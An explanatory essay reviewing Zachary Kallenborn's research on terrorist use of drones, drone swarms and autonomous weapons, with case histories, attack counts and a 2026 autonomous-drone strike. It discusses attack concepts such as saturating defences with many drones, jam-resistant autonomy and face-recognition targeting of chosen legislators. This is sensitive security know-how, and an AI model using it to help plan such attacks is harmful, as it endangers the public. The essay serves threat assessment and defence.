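# Zachary Kallenborn on terrorist use of drones and autonomous systems

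## Who is Kallenborn, and what does he say terrorists have already done with drones?

Zachary Kallenborn is an American security analyst who writes on drone warfare, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. According to Lawfare's author page, *Zachary Kallenborn*, he is a doctoral student in war studies at King's College London and is affiliated with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government, and the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. He was formerly affiliated with START, a US research consortium on terrorism. His main co-authors on drones are Gary Ackerman of the University at Albany, who studies how terrorists choose and invent weapons, and Philipp Bleek of the Middlebury Institute, who works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The three wrote the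 threat assessment *A Plague of Locusts?* (2023). An internship in chemical and biological warfare interested Kallenborn in cataclysmic terrorism, and he took up drone swarms later. He said in a 2023 profile, George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists*, that his job is to look at "the highest risk scenarios", those with the largest consequences for society. He picks his examples for what they suggest about the worst outcome, so they are a poor guide to what a typical attack looks like.

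Kallenborn uses "drone" to mean any uncrewed vehicle, whether it travels in the air, on the ground, on the water or under it. Nearly all the terrorist cases involve aircraft. An autonomous drone carries out some or all of its task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a human directing it at that moment. A multi-drone attack uses several drones at once, whether or not they exchange information.

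Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a monograph for the US Air Force, defined a drone swarm as several uncrewed platforms or weapons that pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour, without human direction, based on what they communicate to one another. Drones miles apart belong to one swarm if they share information that changes what each of them does. A hundred drones flying side by side may instead be what he called "drones en masse", in which one or more people coordinate everything, either live or through instructions programmed in advance.

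He thought the distinction mattered partly because human attention limits how many drones people can direct, and partly because the two arrangements have different weaknesses. But the reason most relevant to terrorism is that anyone who can buy several commercial drones can use them en masse, whereas getting them to communicate and adapt is a significant engineering problem, especially for non-state actors (armed groups or individuals that are not governments).

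The distinction is harder to apply to real events than to define. In a 2021 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn complained that news outlets often say "drone swarm" when they mean many drones. In the same article he credited Israel with the first use of a true swarm in combat, against Hamas in May 2021, though he admitted that little was known about the event. His own usage is sometimes inconsistent. The 2020 monograph illustrates the complex behaviour of swarms with the thousand drones that formed moving pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but drones in light shows normally fly pre-programmed paths, which by his definition makes them drones en masse. No public evidence shows that any of the terrorist attacks described below used a true swarm.

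### The cases he relies on

In HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* (2025), Kallenborn and John Sullivan, a retired Los Angeles sheriff's lieutenant who studies terrorism and organised crime, trace terrorist interest in drones back to Aum Shinrikyo. In the 1990s, this Japanese religious movement explored using a remote-control helicopter to deliver the nerve agent sarin. The case shows that a group intent on mass killing had the idea three decades ago, but it is very weak evidence of capability because the group used no drone in its best-known attack, the 1995 release of sarin on the Tokyo subway.

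The evidence is much stronger for the Islamic State, which launched hundreds of drone attacks in Iraq and Syria, according to Kallenborn and Sullivan. Kallenborn repeatedly cites one episode from the 2016 battle for Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in a May 2017 speech that at one point in the battle there had been 12 "killer bees" in the air, "right overhead and underneath our air superiority". In *Swarming Terror*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) explained that these were simple commercial quadcopters that the Islamic State had fitted with explosives. They saw the event as an early sign of terrorists using many drones at once for spying, propaganda and attack.

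Mosul shows that a non-state actor could put a dozen armed aircraft over troops whose own air force controlled the sky. Nothing in Thomas's remark suggests that the drones communicated with one another, so this was a multi-drone attack or something close to it, rather than a swarm. The Islamic State also governed the city at the time and had territory, workshops and fighters to spare. Few terrorist groups have any of these.

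The 2018 attempt to assassinate Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, was much smaller. The attackers launched two drones, and Maduro escaped. In an essay on the spread of swarm technology, Kallenborn argued that the outcome might have been different had they launched 30. He may be right. An assassin needs only one drone to get through, so numbers help more here than in most attacks. But his argument is a counterfactual, and the case is evidence only that someone was willing to try and that two drones failed. It doesn't show whether the plotters could have flown 30.

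The most damaging event on Kallenborn's list is the September 2019 strike on the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. Saudi Arabia suspended more than half of its daily oil output and did not fully restore it until 31 October. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed responsibility, but Kallenborn and colleagues note that later evidence pointed to Iran. In the 2025 article, Kallenborn and Sullivan attribute attacks on Saudi refineries to Iran and the Houthis together. Abqaiq is good evidence of what drones and missiles can do to an oil plant, but weak evidence of what a non-state group can do alone, because it may have been an act of state warfare.

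A later example has a milder version of the same problem. Kallenborn and Sullivan write that on 10 January 2024 the Houthis launched at least 18 one-way attack drones, along with three anti-ship missiles, at American ships in the Red Sea. Nobody disputes that the Houthis were responsible, but they have a capital city, an army and a state sponsor, so we can learn rather little from their attack about what a cell of five people could do.

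### Counting the attacks

A count of attacks is the best starting point for judging how much harm drones usually do, which striking cases cannot show. Barten and Tin (2022), in *A Counter-Terrorism Medicine Analysis of Drone Attacks*, searched the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of terrorist incidents, for every attack with an aerial drone between 1 January 1970 and 31 December 2019. For each attack they recorded the place, the number and type of drones, any related attacks, and the dead and injured. Tin has also published with Kallenborn, on opioids as a terrorist weapon.

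Barten and Tin found 76 drone attacks, the first in 2016, with yearly totals ranging from 4 to 36. The attacks killed 50 people and injured 132, or about 0.7 deaths and 1.7 injuries per attack. The deadliest killed six. The database lists 47 of the 76 as successful. Attackers used more than one drone in 22% of cases and never more than five. Barten and Tin concluded that explosives carried by drones appeared less lethal than traditional explosive attacks, but they expected larger payloads, swarming and the possible use of CBRN weapons to change that.

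These figures are low, which helps correct the impression left by reading only about Mosul and Abqaiq. But a total of 76 attacks by all groups worldwide is inconsistent with hundreds by the Islamic State alone, and a maximum of five drones is inconsistent with the 12 over Mosul. This is probably because much of the Islamic State's drone use was combat against soldiers, which a terrorism database is not designed to capture in full. The count therefore covers drone terrorism in a narrow sense and understates what armed groups have done with drones in war.

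The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt compiled a broader dataset of drone attacks by non-state actors from 2006 to 2023. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that 57.8% of the attacks struck hard targets, meaning defended ones, down from 71.4% in his 2020 study.

### From October 2023 to December 2026

The period Barten and Tin studied ended before the attacks that now dominate the subject. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies used drones in their assault on Israel. *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, the fullest analysis, published in the research journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, calls the day a watershed because drones were integral to a combined-arms attack, in which different kinds of forces and weapons support each other. The Islamic State had also combined drones with ground forces, but drones were more central to Hamas's plan, which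 used small ones for precise strikes on sensitive, high-value defences. Gunmen on the ground did most of the killing that day, so a table of deaths per drone would miss what the drones contributed. This limits how much reassurance the 2022 casualty count can offer.

On 28 January 2024, a single one-way attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. The US government blamed Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The attack killed half as many people as the worst one in Barten and Tin's data, but the group behind it, like the Houthis, had state backing.

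West Africa is a better test because the groups there have no comparable patron. In late October 2025, Islamic State West Africa Province attacked four Nigerian military positions at once, and armed drones played a key role. The attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base before Nigerian troops drove them off, killing 50 of them, according to Solano (2026) in *Drone Terror Rising*, an article first published in a US Africa Command magazine. Solano also cites a Moroccan think tank's count of more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, between September 2023 and June 2025, with 82% in the last four months of that period. In one of them, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, assaulted a Malian base at Boulikessi, and more than 100 soldiers died.

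The article gives death totals for whole assaults and does not separate the people killed by drones from those killed by gunmen, so it would be a mistake to attribute those deaths to drones. Medical evidence points to guns. *The Evolution of Terrorism-Related Injuries in the Sahel* (2026), which draws on the experience of local surgical teams, reports that firearms remain the most frequently used weapon and describes drones as a newer threat. It also cautions that bomb victims may die before they reach a hospital, which would inflate the share of gunshot wounds among surgeons' patients.

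Drone attacks are now reported almost routinely in northwest Pakistan. A quadcopter attack killed two civilians in Bannu in September 2026 (Nasruminallah, *Two civilians killed in Bannu quadcopter attack, police say*, 2026). At the start of November, another drone injured at least three police at a camp for displaced people (Press Trust of India, *Three policemen injured in drone attack in Pakistan*, 2026). A month later, four traffic police suffered minor injuries in an attack near the Afghan border (Geo News, *Four traffic cops injured in drone attack in KP's Khyber*, 2026). Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, but their toll is close to the earlier average of at most one death and a couple of injuries per attack.

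Individuals and small cells have had much less success with drones than organised groups. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) found that most of their drone plots failed, even as more of them tried. In October 2025, Belgian police uncovered a plot to attack politicians, including Prime Minister Bart De Wever, with a weapon carried by a drone. In March 2026, Kuwait arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell that had at least half a dozen small commercial drones. In the United States, Skylar Philippi pleaded guilty in September 2025 to planning to attack a Tennessee power station with an explosive drone. Police had arrested Philippi before the drone was flown.

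The most prominent plot of 2026 also failed to reach its target. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* describes an alleged plan to attack a cage-fighting event on the White House grounds on 14 June, using explosive drones to force an evacuation and snipers to shoot officials and others as they fled. By July, eight men stood accused, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026). Smyth (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *2 of 8 men charged in thwarted attack on UFC cage-fighting show* that two of them pleaded not guilty on 16 July and that the judge set their trial for 14 September.

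It is unclear how close the group came to carrying out an attack. The alleged organiser wrote of having one drone and working on more, but DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reviewed the first complaints and found that they described guns and marked-up maps but no confirmed explosive drone. Altman (2026), in *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight*, found no public information on whether the accused had the means to do what they discussed. Altman also noted that the plan did not require the drones to hit anything, because they were meant to cause panic.

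### Still an experiment?

Kallenborn and Sullivan judged in 2025 that terrorist and criminal use of drones was "still fundamentally in an experimental phase", especially in the United States. There had been only a few attempted armed attacks with drones there, though drone smuggling was increasingly common. They expected use to expand as groups grew comfortable with the technology and saw it work.

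The judgement that terrorist drone use is "experimental" has held up for the United States. Philippi never launched, and the public case against the White House plotters contains much talk about drones but little sign of a usable weapon. Elsewhere, the word was already questionable when they wrote it. In their own HSToday article, they describe gangs and cartels in Mexico, Ecuador and Brazil "regularly" using drones against rivals, police and soldiers. JNIM's burst of attacks in the spring of 2025 and the coordinated raids in Nigeria that autumn also look like the work of organisations that have finished testing simple drones and put them into regular service. One could still defend the word by saying that such groups are learning what drones are good for, and the authors do warn that a novel weapon is not necessarily a better one. The label fits lone actors, small cells and any non-state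 attempt at a true drone swarm, of which the public record so far has no confirmed example.

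## What would many drones give terrorists, and what stands in their way?

In 2022 Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek set out why terrorists might want to attack with many drones at once, and why few would manage it. They made the full argument in *A Plague of Locusts?*, which the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* published online in May. *Swarming Terror*, a short version for policymakers, followed in June.

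In the first half of the long article, Kallenborn and colleagues draw on research into terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and CBRN terrorism. These are sensible choices because an attack with many drones has something in common with each. A drone can carry a bomb up to its victim, as a suicide bomber does, without the attacker having to die. Drones also give a small group some of an air force's abilities, such as flying over walls and checkpoints. Past attempts by terrorist groups to acquire chemical or biological weapons can help in judging whether terrorists will take up a difficult new weapon. The second half assesses the threat by motivation (which groups would want such an attack) and capability (which could carry one out).

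The authors call this theoretical assessment preliminary. It relies on analogy and argument rather than measurement. It can help explain why a group might find the idea attractive, but it can't be used to estimate how many groups will act on it or how many people they would kill.

### What numbers add

Kallenborn and colleagues wrote in *Swarming Terror* that five drones can do five times the damage of one, all else being equal. They expected the real gain to be larger because defences coped badly with many drones at once. Some detectors could follow only one drone at a time, and a defender who has to catch drones one by one may not have time to catch them all.

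The number of drones matters most in an assassination, since the attacker needs only one hit. If each drone independently had a 5% chance of reaching the victim, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that at least one of *n* drones would get through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10% for two drones, the number used in the 2018 attempt on Maduro, and about 79% for the 30 that Kallenborn imagined in their place.

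This calculation is weakest in assuming that the drones succeed or fail independently. If one defence cuts the radio link to every drone at once, or the wind is too strong for any of them, 30 may do no better than two. A prepared defender can also stop most of a large attack. On 26 November 2024 Russia launched 188 long-range drones at Ukraine, then a record for one night, and Ukraine reported shooting down or diverting all but 17. Few public events have anything like Ukraine's air defences, so the authors' point still holds for most of the targets they worry about, but it depends on the defender being unprepared.

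The long article also lists lower risk to the attackers, precision and publicity among the attractions for terrorists, according to a published summary of the findings by Kallenborn and colleagues. Precision leads the researchers to consider mass discriminatory terrorism, an attack on many chosen individuals. Publicity may be the easiest of these benefits to obtain. Dass's review found that most drone plots by lone actors failed, but Dass thinks drones can have a substantial psychological effect even though they carry little.

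### Why not use a truck?

The authors themselves raise the most awkward objection to the idea. Affordable commercial drones carry a few pounds at most, so a terrorist might do better to load a bomb into a rental truck, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995.

For a group that only wants to kill as many people as possible, I don't think the assessment has a good answer.

Even if each carried four pounds of explosives, 50 drones would deliver only 200 pounds. The truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing carried more than two tons and killed 168 people.

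Drones compare better with truck bombs when a truck can't reach the target. Bollards and fences stop vehicles, and a truck bomb can't pick one politician out of a crowd. The objection therefore narrows the threat but doesn't remove it. Many drones make most sense for a group that wants to attack a particular person, or a valuable and fragile target behind barriers.

### Fifty drones, thirteen pilots

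Control is the harder obstacle. A terrorist could order 50 drones online, but someone then has to keep them from hitting buildings and one another while steering them toward a target. *Swarming Terror* cites an estimate from Cummings and Mitchell (2008), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, that a pilot's ability to achieve the mission plummets beyond about four drones at once. At four drones per pilot, the attack would need 13 pilots.

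Most terrorist cells have only a few members. A large, rich organisation might train 13 pilots but would still have to coordinate them, and the authors consider this all but impossible for a lone attacker or small cell. Secrecy makes coordination harder, because people who are not supposed to know one another can't easily rehearse together. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* attributes the past preference for single drones to the compartmentalised networks terrorists use to avoid detection.

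The limit of four drones per person varies with how long each drone can fly alone and how long it then needs attention. Researchers compare these two times to estimate "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can supervise. If a drone can fly unattended for three minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can in principle rotate among four. Delays reduce this number, because drones wait while the operator deals with others or fails to notice that they need help. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, Cummings and Mitchell found that delays in noticing cut capacity by 36% compared with a model that had no waiting. The same reduction would leave the operator in the example able to supervise fewer than three drones.

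Better software lowers the number of pilots needed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots in the programme's field studies, although the workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. That is 25 times the number of drones per person in *Swarming Terror*, but it took a government research programme to achieve. The 13-pilot figure is best read as an estimate for people flying ordinary drones by hand.

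It also doesn't apply to drones that follow instructions written in advance, which Kallenborn would class as drones en masse. By 2021 a Chinese light show had flown 3,051 of them at once. Such drones need few people to run them in flight, but unlike a swarm, they can't adapt together when something unexpected happens.

If drones share their positions and the obstacles they have met, they can keep their distance from one another, and one person can direct the whole group. Instead of a pilot for each drone, software must then combine readings from several sensors, resolve conflicts and decide which drone does what. Mistakes can also spread through the group. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, Kallenborn (2024) gives the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, after which others do the same.

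### An easy programming problem?

Kallenborn had made all this sound much easier a year before *Swarming Terror*. In *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm*, first published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 5 April 2021, he called the creation of a swarm "fundamentally a programming problem". His main evidence was Perdix, a group of 103 small drones that the US military launched from a fighter aircraft over California in October 2016. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed it with commercial components. If students could do this, he argued, the global spread of swarms was "virtually inevitable", especially since anyone who has written the algorithms can share them.

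In the same essay, Kallenborn wrote that a swarm "would only need 39,000 armed drones" to match the potential harm of the Nagasaki bomb, or perhaps fewer if each could harm several people. The calculation seems to use a low estimate of the deaths at Nagasaki and count one death per drone. It assumes that practically every drone works, gets past the defences and kills someone, whereas the terrorist attacks on record have averaged less than one death each. The swarm would also be almost 13 times the size of the Chinese light show, with every drone armed. The figure is a theoretical maximum and a poor guide to what a terrorist might do, and Kallenborn himself said that most swarms would do far less harm.

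Two months earlier, the *Bulletin* had published a more sceptical account, *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021), which stated that "Swarming isn't easy" and that true swarms did not yet exist on the battlefield. Small, cheap drones have little room for batteries, computing power or good sensors, and most research took place in simulations or laboratories. When the US military tested two cooperating weapons in December 2020, the weapons bombed the wrong target. Verbruggen did not count even Perdix as a fully developed swarm, which weakens the inference from the students' success.

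The 2021 essay and the 2022 assessment can both be right, partly because they concern different builders. The essay is mainly about states, which can pay for laboratories and test ranges and survive years of failure. Kallenborn cites an estimate that Ukraine was at one stage losing 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, its army would lose 39,000 drones in about four months. A terrorist group flying that many by hand, with four drones per pilot, would need 9,750 pilots.

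But the difference between states and cells can't be the whole explanation, because the students were not a state. A few gifted engineers are closer in size to a terrorist cell than to an army. The students could test their work openly, and failure in their mission would hurt nobody, whereas a cell must practise without attracting attention and then succeed on its first real attempt. This explains much of the gap, though the 2022 article is hard to reconcile with the essay's remark that getting drones to collaborate and drop bombs was no longer novel.

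In the Modern War Institute's *Swarm Clouds on the Horizon* (2024), Kallenborn drew a better distinction than he had before, between simple swarms, which he expected to spread quickly, and large, advanced ones, which he did not. The US Naval Postgraduate School had built a swarm of 50 aircraft from off-the-shelf technology almost a decade earlier. He added that a lone terrorist could build a crude aircraft in a garage but not a Predator drone with a 66-foot wingspan. On this view, a capable group might one day operate a few dozen simple drones that cooperate a little, but the Nagasaki scenario remains out of its reach.

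The 2022 assessment's points about organisation are likely to hold for longer than its points about technology. A cell will always be short of people and places to practise, but software gets easier to obtain once somebody else has written it. Kallenborn noted that the programs needed to turn drones into a swarm could be carried on a thumb drive. Commercial packages already let one operator run a few drones together, although he expected them to need substantial changes for military use.

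### Three later tests

An attack with many drones can still fail against strong defenses. In January 2024 the Houthis launched at least 18 drones along with missiles, and US Central Command said that American and British forces shot them all down. Drones of this type usually fly a preset route, so the Houthis did not need a pilot for each one. They did need a supply of long-range drones, which Iran helped them get. Kallenborn and colleagues had listed state sponsorship as one route to a multi-drone capability, along with home development, theft and cyberattack, and had named the Houthis among the most likely users.

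Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was much more ambitious. Ukrainian operatives hid 117 small quadcopters in trucks, which unwitting Russian drivers took near five airbases. Kallenborn and Sullivan reported in HSToday that the United States estimated the attack hit 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 of them. They judged that a non-state actor would find such a complex operation "quite difficult".

The pilot calculation supports them. At four drones per person, the Spiderweb attack would have needed 30 pilots, but Ukraine used far more. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the number of operators corresponded to the number of drones and that the preparations had taken more than 18 months. Even a state with some of the world's most experienced drone pilots did not rely on a swarm to do the flying. But Spiderweb weakens the objection about payloads, since small drones destroyed some of Russia's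 most valuable aircraft.

A less famous case, from Syria, also suggests that expertise is a bottleneck. In late 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had sent about 150 drones and about 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that soon afterwards overthrew the Assad government.

### Slow growth or sudden bursts?

Kallenborn and Sullivan expect drone use to grow with experience. In early 2025, two scholars of terrorist innovation proposed a less gradual pattern, punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. In their account, terrorists experimented with drones without much success until 2014. The Islamic State then transformed terrorist drone use, reaching 60 to 100 drone bombings a month in the spring of 2016, and from 2018 most groups copied its methods without going beyond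 them. The scholars expected the war in Ukraine to set off another burst, with more drones that fly faster and farther.

Their explanation of the Islamic State's success with drones is close to Kallenborn's account of the obstacles. The group had territory, technical specialists and an international supply network, and one front company handled over $500,000 of drone-related purchases in six months. They thought groups without such assets would struggle to sustain a large campaign, but a patient group might stockpile drones for a single attack. They also expected terrorists to use teams of human pilots, assisted by software, before any autonomous swarm.

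A few quiet years offer some reassurance if terrorist use of drones grows gradually, but little if it comes in bursts, because the next successful innovator may change the threat within months.

A few months later, a journalist who specialises in military drones argued that copying the whole Spiderweb operation would be highly ambitious for terrorists, but that its ingredients were commercially available and a smaller attack on a poorly defended target would take much less effort. Smaller attacks might therefore matter more than spectacular ones. This is compatible with Kallenborn and Sullivan's view, since they described only an attack as complex as Spiderweb as "quite difficult".

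The evidence since then favours a burst in frequency. Muresan (2026), in a report for Finabel, which promotes cooperation between European armies, cites more than 100 recorded cases of jihadist drone use in West Africa since 2023. These were followed by an attack, claimed by the Islamic State, on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. *The ungoverned sky*, a study of domestic extremism by Paterson and Khalil (2026) for Australia's Lowy Institute, found that violent plots involving drones had increased sharply over five years. Neither finding shows how many drones each group used at once, so the forecast about scale remains unproven. Groups could carry out a hundred attacks with one or two drones each without overcoming the pilot problem.

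States are starting to overcome the difficulty of coordinating many drones. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun to deploy armed swarms whose members use artificial intelligence to coordinate. Terrorists do not automatically gain that ability, but Kallenborn has pointed out that an enemy can recover fallen drones from a battlefield and study how they work. A swarm built to absorb losses will leave many behind.

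## What would autonomy change?

Kallenborn expects autonomy to help terrorists in four ways. Software could reduce the pilot's workload, keep a drone on course when police jam its radio link, let the attacker stay farther from the attack, and choose the victims. Only the last requires a drone that selects its own targets.

One person can fly only so many drones, so autonomy would help by reducing the operator's workload. In his 2020 monograph, Kallenborn pointed out that each function a swarm performs for itself is one fewer for the operator to watch. Even an operator who only approved each shot would struggle with a large swarm, because so many sensors would be sending information at once. He also cited a RAND Corporation study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. Burnout matters less to a cell planning a single attack, which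 needs its operators to stay attentive only on the day, than to an air force that needs the same people month after month.

Jamming may be the more important issue for police, because American drone defences have often relied on it. Kallenborn and Sullivan argued in HSToday that more autonomous drones would resist jamming better, which could leave officers deciding whether to shoot at drones above a crowd. Operation Spiderweb supports their argument, since The Strategist reported that Ukraine's drones stayed locked on their targets after Russian jamming cut the pilots' links. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports more cautiously that backup software finished guiding the drones "in some cases". In either account, the software did not have to decide what to attack in order to resist jamming.

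A drone without a pilot can still be sent off course. In Russia's mass drone attack of November 2024, Ukraine diverted 95 drones by feeding them false satellite positions, according to the 2025 article *On the Horizon*. Kallenborn and Sullivan were more worried about drones that navigate by recognising the terrain. Such drones may also be harder to detect. In Texas A&M University's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026), Dan DeBree of the university's Bush School explains that police often detect a drone by its radio exchange with the operator. Without that exchange, they need radar or acoustic sensors, which can have a short range.

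Autonomy would reduce the risk to attackers less than it might seem, because anyone flying a drone by remote control is already some distance from the target. *Moving Targets* suggests that autonomy could let attackers leave the country before the attack begins. But police arrested Philippi and the men accused of the White House plot before any drone flew. Autonomy would not have helped them, and a cell that needs extra months to develop and test software gives investigators more time to find it.

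### Flying, recognising and attacking

Automatic navigation is the oldest and most widely available of these abilities. Russia's Shahed drones typically follow programmed waypoints, then dive at preset coordinates. They can't search for a target or detect that it has moved.

Recognition is harder because the software has to find an object in a changing picture. *On the Horizon* describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. Either a human or the software can then decide whether to attack. Most commonly, a human picks the target and the software steers the drone through the final approach, even if the control link fails. By late 2024, reports described thousands of Ukrainian drones flying themselves into targets. That figure shows how common automatic steering had become, but gives little indication of how often software chose the target.

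The decision to attack is harder to automate if it has to be lawful. A rule to hit whatever the software recognises adds little difficulty, but a lawful system would have to deal with ambiguous cases. Kallenborn's monograph gives the examples of a man carrying a rifle who may be a farmer, and a soldier who may be too ill or badly wounded to be a legitimate target. A terrorist group doesn't have to resolve such cases, because it doesn't accept the legal standard.

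### An attack on chosen legislators

The most original idea in *Swarming Terror*, mass discriminatory terrorism, is based on precise recognition. Kallenborn and colleagues defined it as an attack on a large number of specific individuals "with minimal extraneous casualties". Their example is a swarm that attacks Congress and kills only the terrorists' political opponents. Kallenborn and Sullivan later narrowed the example to members who had voted for a particular bill.

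Terrorists have usually had to choose between killing a few selected people and killing many people more or less at random. An attack of this kind would let them kill many selected people, which might appeal to a group that wants to punish a faction without losing everyone else's sympathy. The idea is still hypothetical, however, and the Congress example does not account for some practical matters, such as legislators doing most of their voting indoors.

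It also seems to contradict Kallenborn's proposal two years earlier, in 2020, that governments classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. By "fully autonomous" he meant that the drones both move and select targets by themselves. He argued that a swarm can grow until it passes any threshold for mass harm, and that it cannot reliably distinguish civilians from military targets. Movement matters to the second point. A gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic sea ice threatens hardly anyone, he wrote, but one with wheels could roll into a research station.

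Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks. The monograph says that current technology cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants "except for specific pre-defined targets". Legislators on a list are predefined targets because someone has already chosen them from voting records, so the software only has to match faces. It doesn't have to judge whether anyone is armed, wounded or surrendering. A swarm that hit every listed legislator and nobody else would be extremely precise, but it would still ignore the distinction between combatants and civilians that the law of war requires, because legislators are civilians.

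Kallenborn was less careful in the short version of his argument he wrote for the Modern War Institute, where he called such swarms "inherently unable" to distinguish military from civilian targets and left out the exception. If the inability were inherent, better software could never remove it. The monograph makes the more defensible claim that the inability applies in the near term, and it discusses the view of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots may one day distinguish targets better than soldiers do.

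The classification has limited relevance to terrorists. Kallenborn wanted it partly so that treaties on the seabed and outer space would cover these swarms, but those treaties bind states. He also recommended tighter export controls, which could make the technology harder for terrorists to obtain. The label also describes what a very large swarm could do. He conceded that a swarm with a single lightly armed drone would not meet any meaningful threshold for mass casualties.

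### One wrong target in a thousand

In his 2021 essay on swarms, Kallenborn illustrated why even good software would be dangerous. If a well-tested autonomous weapon hits the wrong target 0.1% of the time, a thousand engagements would produce one wrong target on average, with a 63% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. The 39,000 drones in his Nagasaki scenario would hit about 39 wrong targets.

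If a terrorist group used 50 drones that each attacked once, the expected number of wrong targets would be only 0.05, and the chance of any mistake would be about 5%. Most terrorists would welcome software that accurate. The illustration is therefore an argument about armies that use these weapons in great numbers, and only a much higher error rate would trouble a small group.

Real error rates might well be much higher than 0.1%, which Kallenborn chose as a generous assumption and did not measure. Mistakes may also come in clusters, since errors can spread through a swarm. An average of one in a thousand could mean many attacks with no mistakes and then one in which most of the drones target the wrong people.

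Searching a crowd for faces is harder still. Software that wrongly matches one stranger in a thousand to somebody on its list would pick out about ten people in a crowd of 10,000 strangers, even if nobody on the list was there. Rain, shadow and poor camera angles would cause more errors, and an explosion can injure people standing beside a correctly identified victim. An attack with "minimal extraneous casualties" therefore requires much more than a drone that can recognise a face.

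The monograph lists reasons why states might refuse full autonomy: a coding error could kill their own people, the public might object, or a stray swarm could draw another country into the war. Most of these reasons matter mainly to a government with voters and neighbours to consider. A terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible loses little when its software picks the wrong person.

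But that group also gains little from facial recognition. Kallenborn and Sullivan imagine drones that fly a programmed route to a crowded square and then use facial recognition to choose whom to bomb. For attackers who don't care which people die, facial recognition adds difficulty for no benefit. It helps attackers who do care, but they have the most to lose from a mistake, since killing a bystander or an ally would spoil their message. Unreliable software is therefore a real obstacle to mass discriminatory terrorism, but it does little to prevent indiscriminate killing.

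Some groups fall in between. They want to kill particular people and accept that others will die too. False matches might not deter them, but missing the intended victim would.

### A car bomb without a driver

In 2025 Kallenborn and Sullivan extended the argument to road vehicles. They noted that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, claimed a fleet of more than 1,500 cars in the United States. In theory, they wrote, a non-state actor could send a self-driving car loaded with explosives against a government building or a crowd. This would be a suicide attack "without the suicide", and groups whose members are unwilling to die might adopt the tactic.

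An autonomous car can carry far more than a small aerial drone. Its advantage over older methods is limited, though, because attackers have long been able to park a vehicle bomb and walk away, as in the Oklahoma City bombing. Autonomy would matter mainly when the vehicle has to be moving during the attack and nobody is willing to be inside it.

Kallenborn and Sullivan gave the best reply themselves when they noted that federal buildings have had bollards and fences for decades, which should work as well against a self-driving car as against an ordinary car bomb. They added that companies' identity checks and vehicle monitoring might reduce the threat further. Crowds and buildings without barriers would still be in danger, but they are already exposed to attackers with ordinary cars. Kallenborn and Sullivan described no case of a terrorist using a self-driving car this way.

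### What states have done

By late 2026 there was good evidence that states had let software choose targets in war. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the *New York Times* in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Two widely read accounts draw on that investigation, DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

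According to the original report, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. Semafor wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the expert whom Kramer cites, made the narrower claim that it would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

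Several pieces of evidence support the account. Wreckage from this and other attacks in the city contained commercial Nvidia minicomputers and no antennas, so nobody could have been steering by radio. DroneXL points out that a missing antenna alone would prove little, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. The software is stronger evidence. It was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see the stored images of terrain and the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. *Times* reporters photographed the minicomputers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its product.

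The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. These deaths resulted from a failure of navigation, which is supposedly the easy part. Kallenborn's 0.1% illustration leaves out such failures because it counts only wrongly chosen targets.

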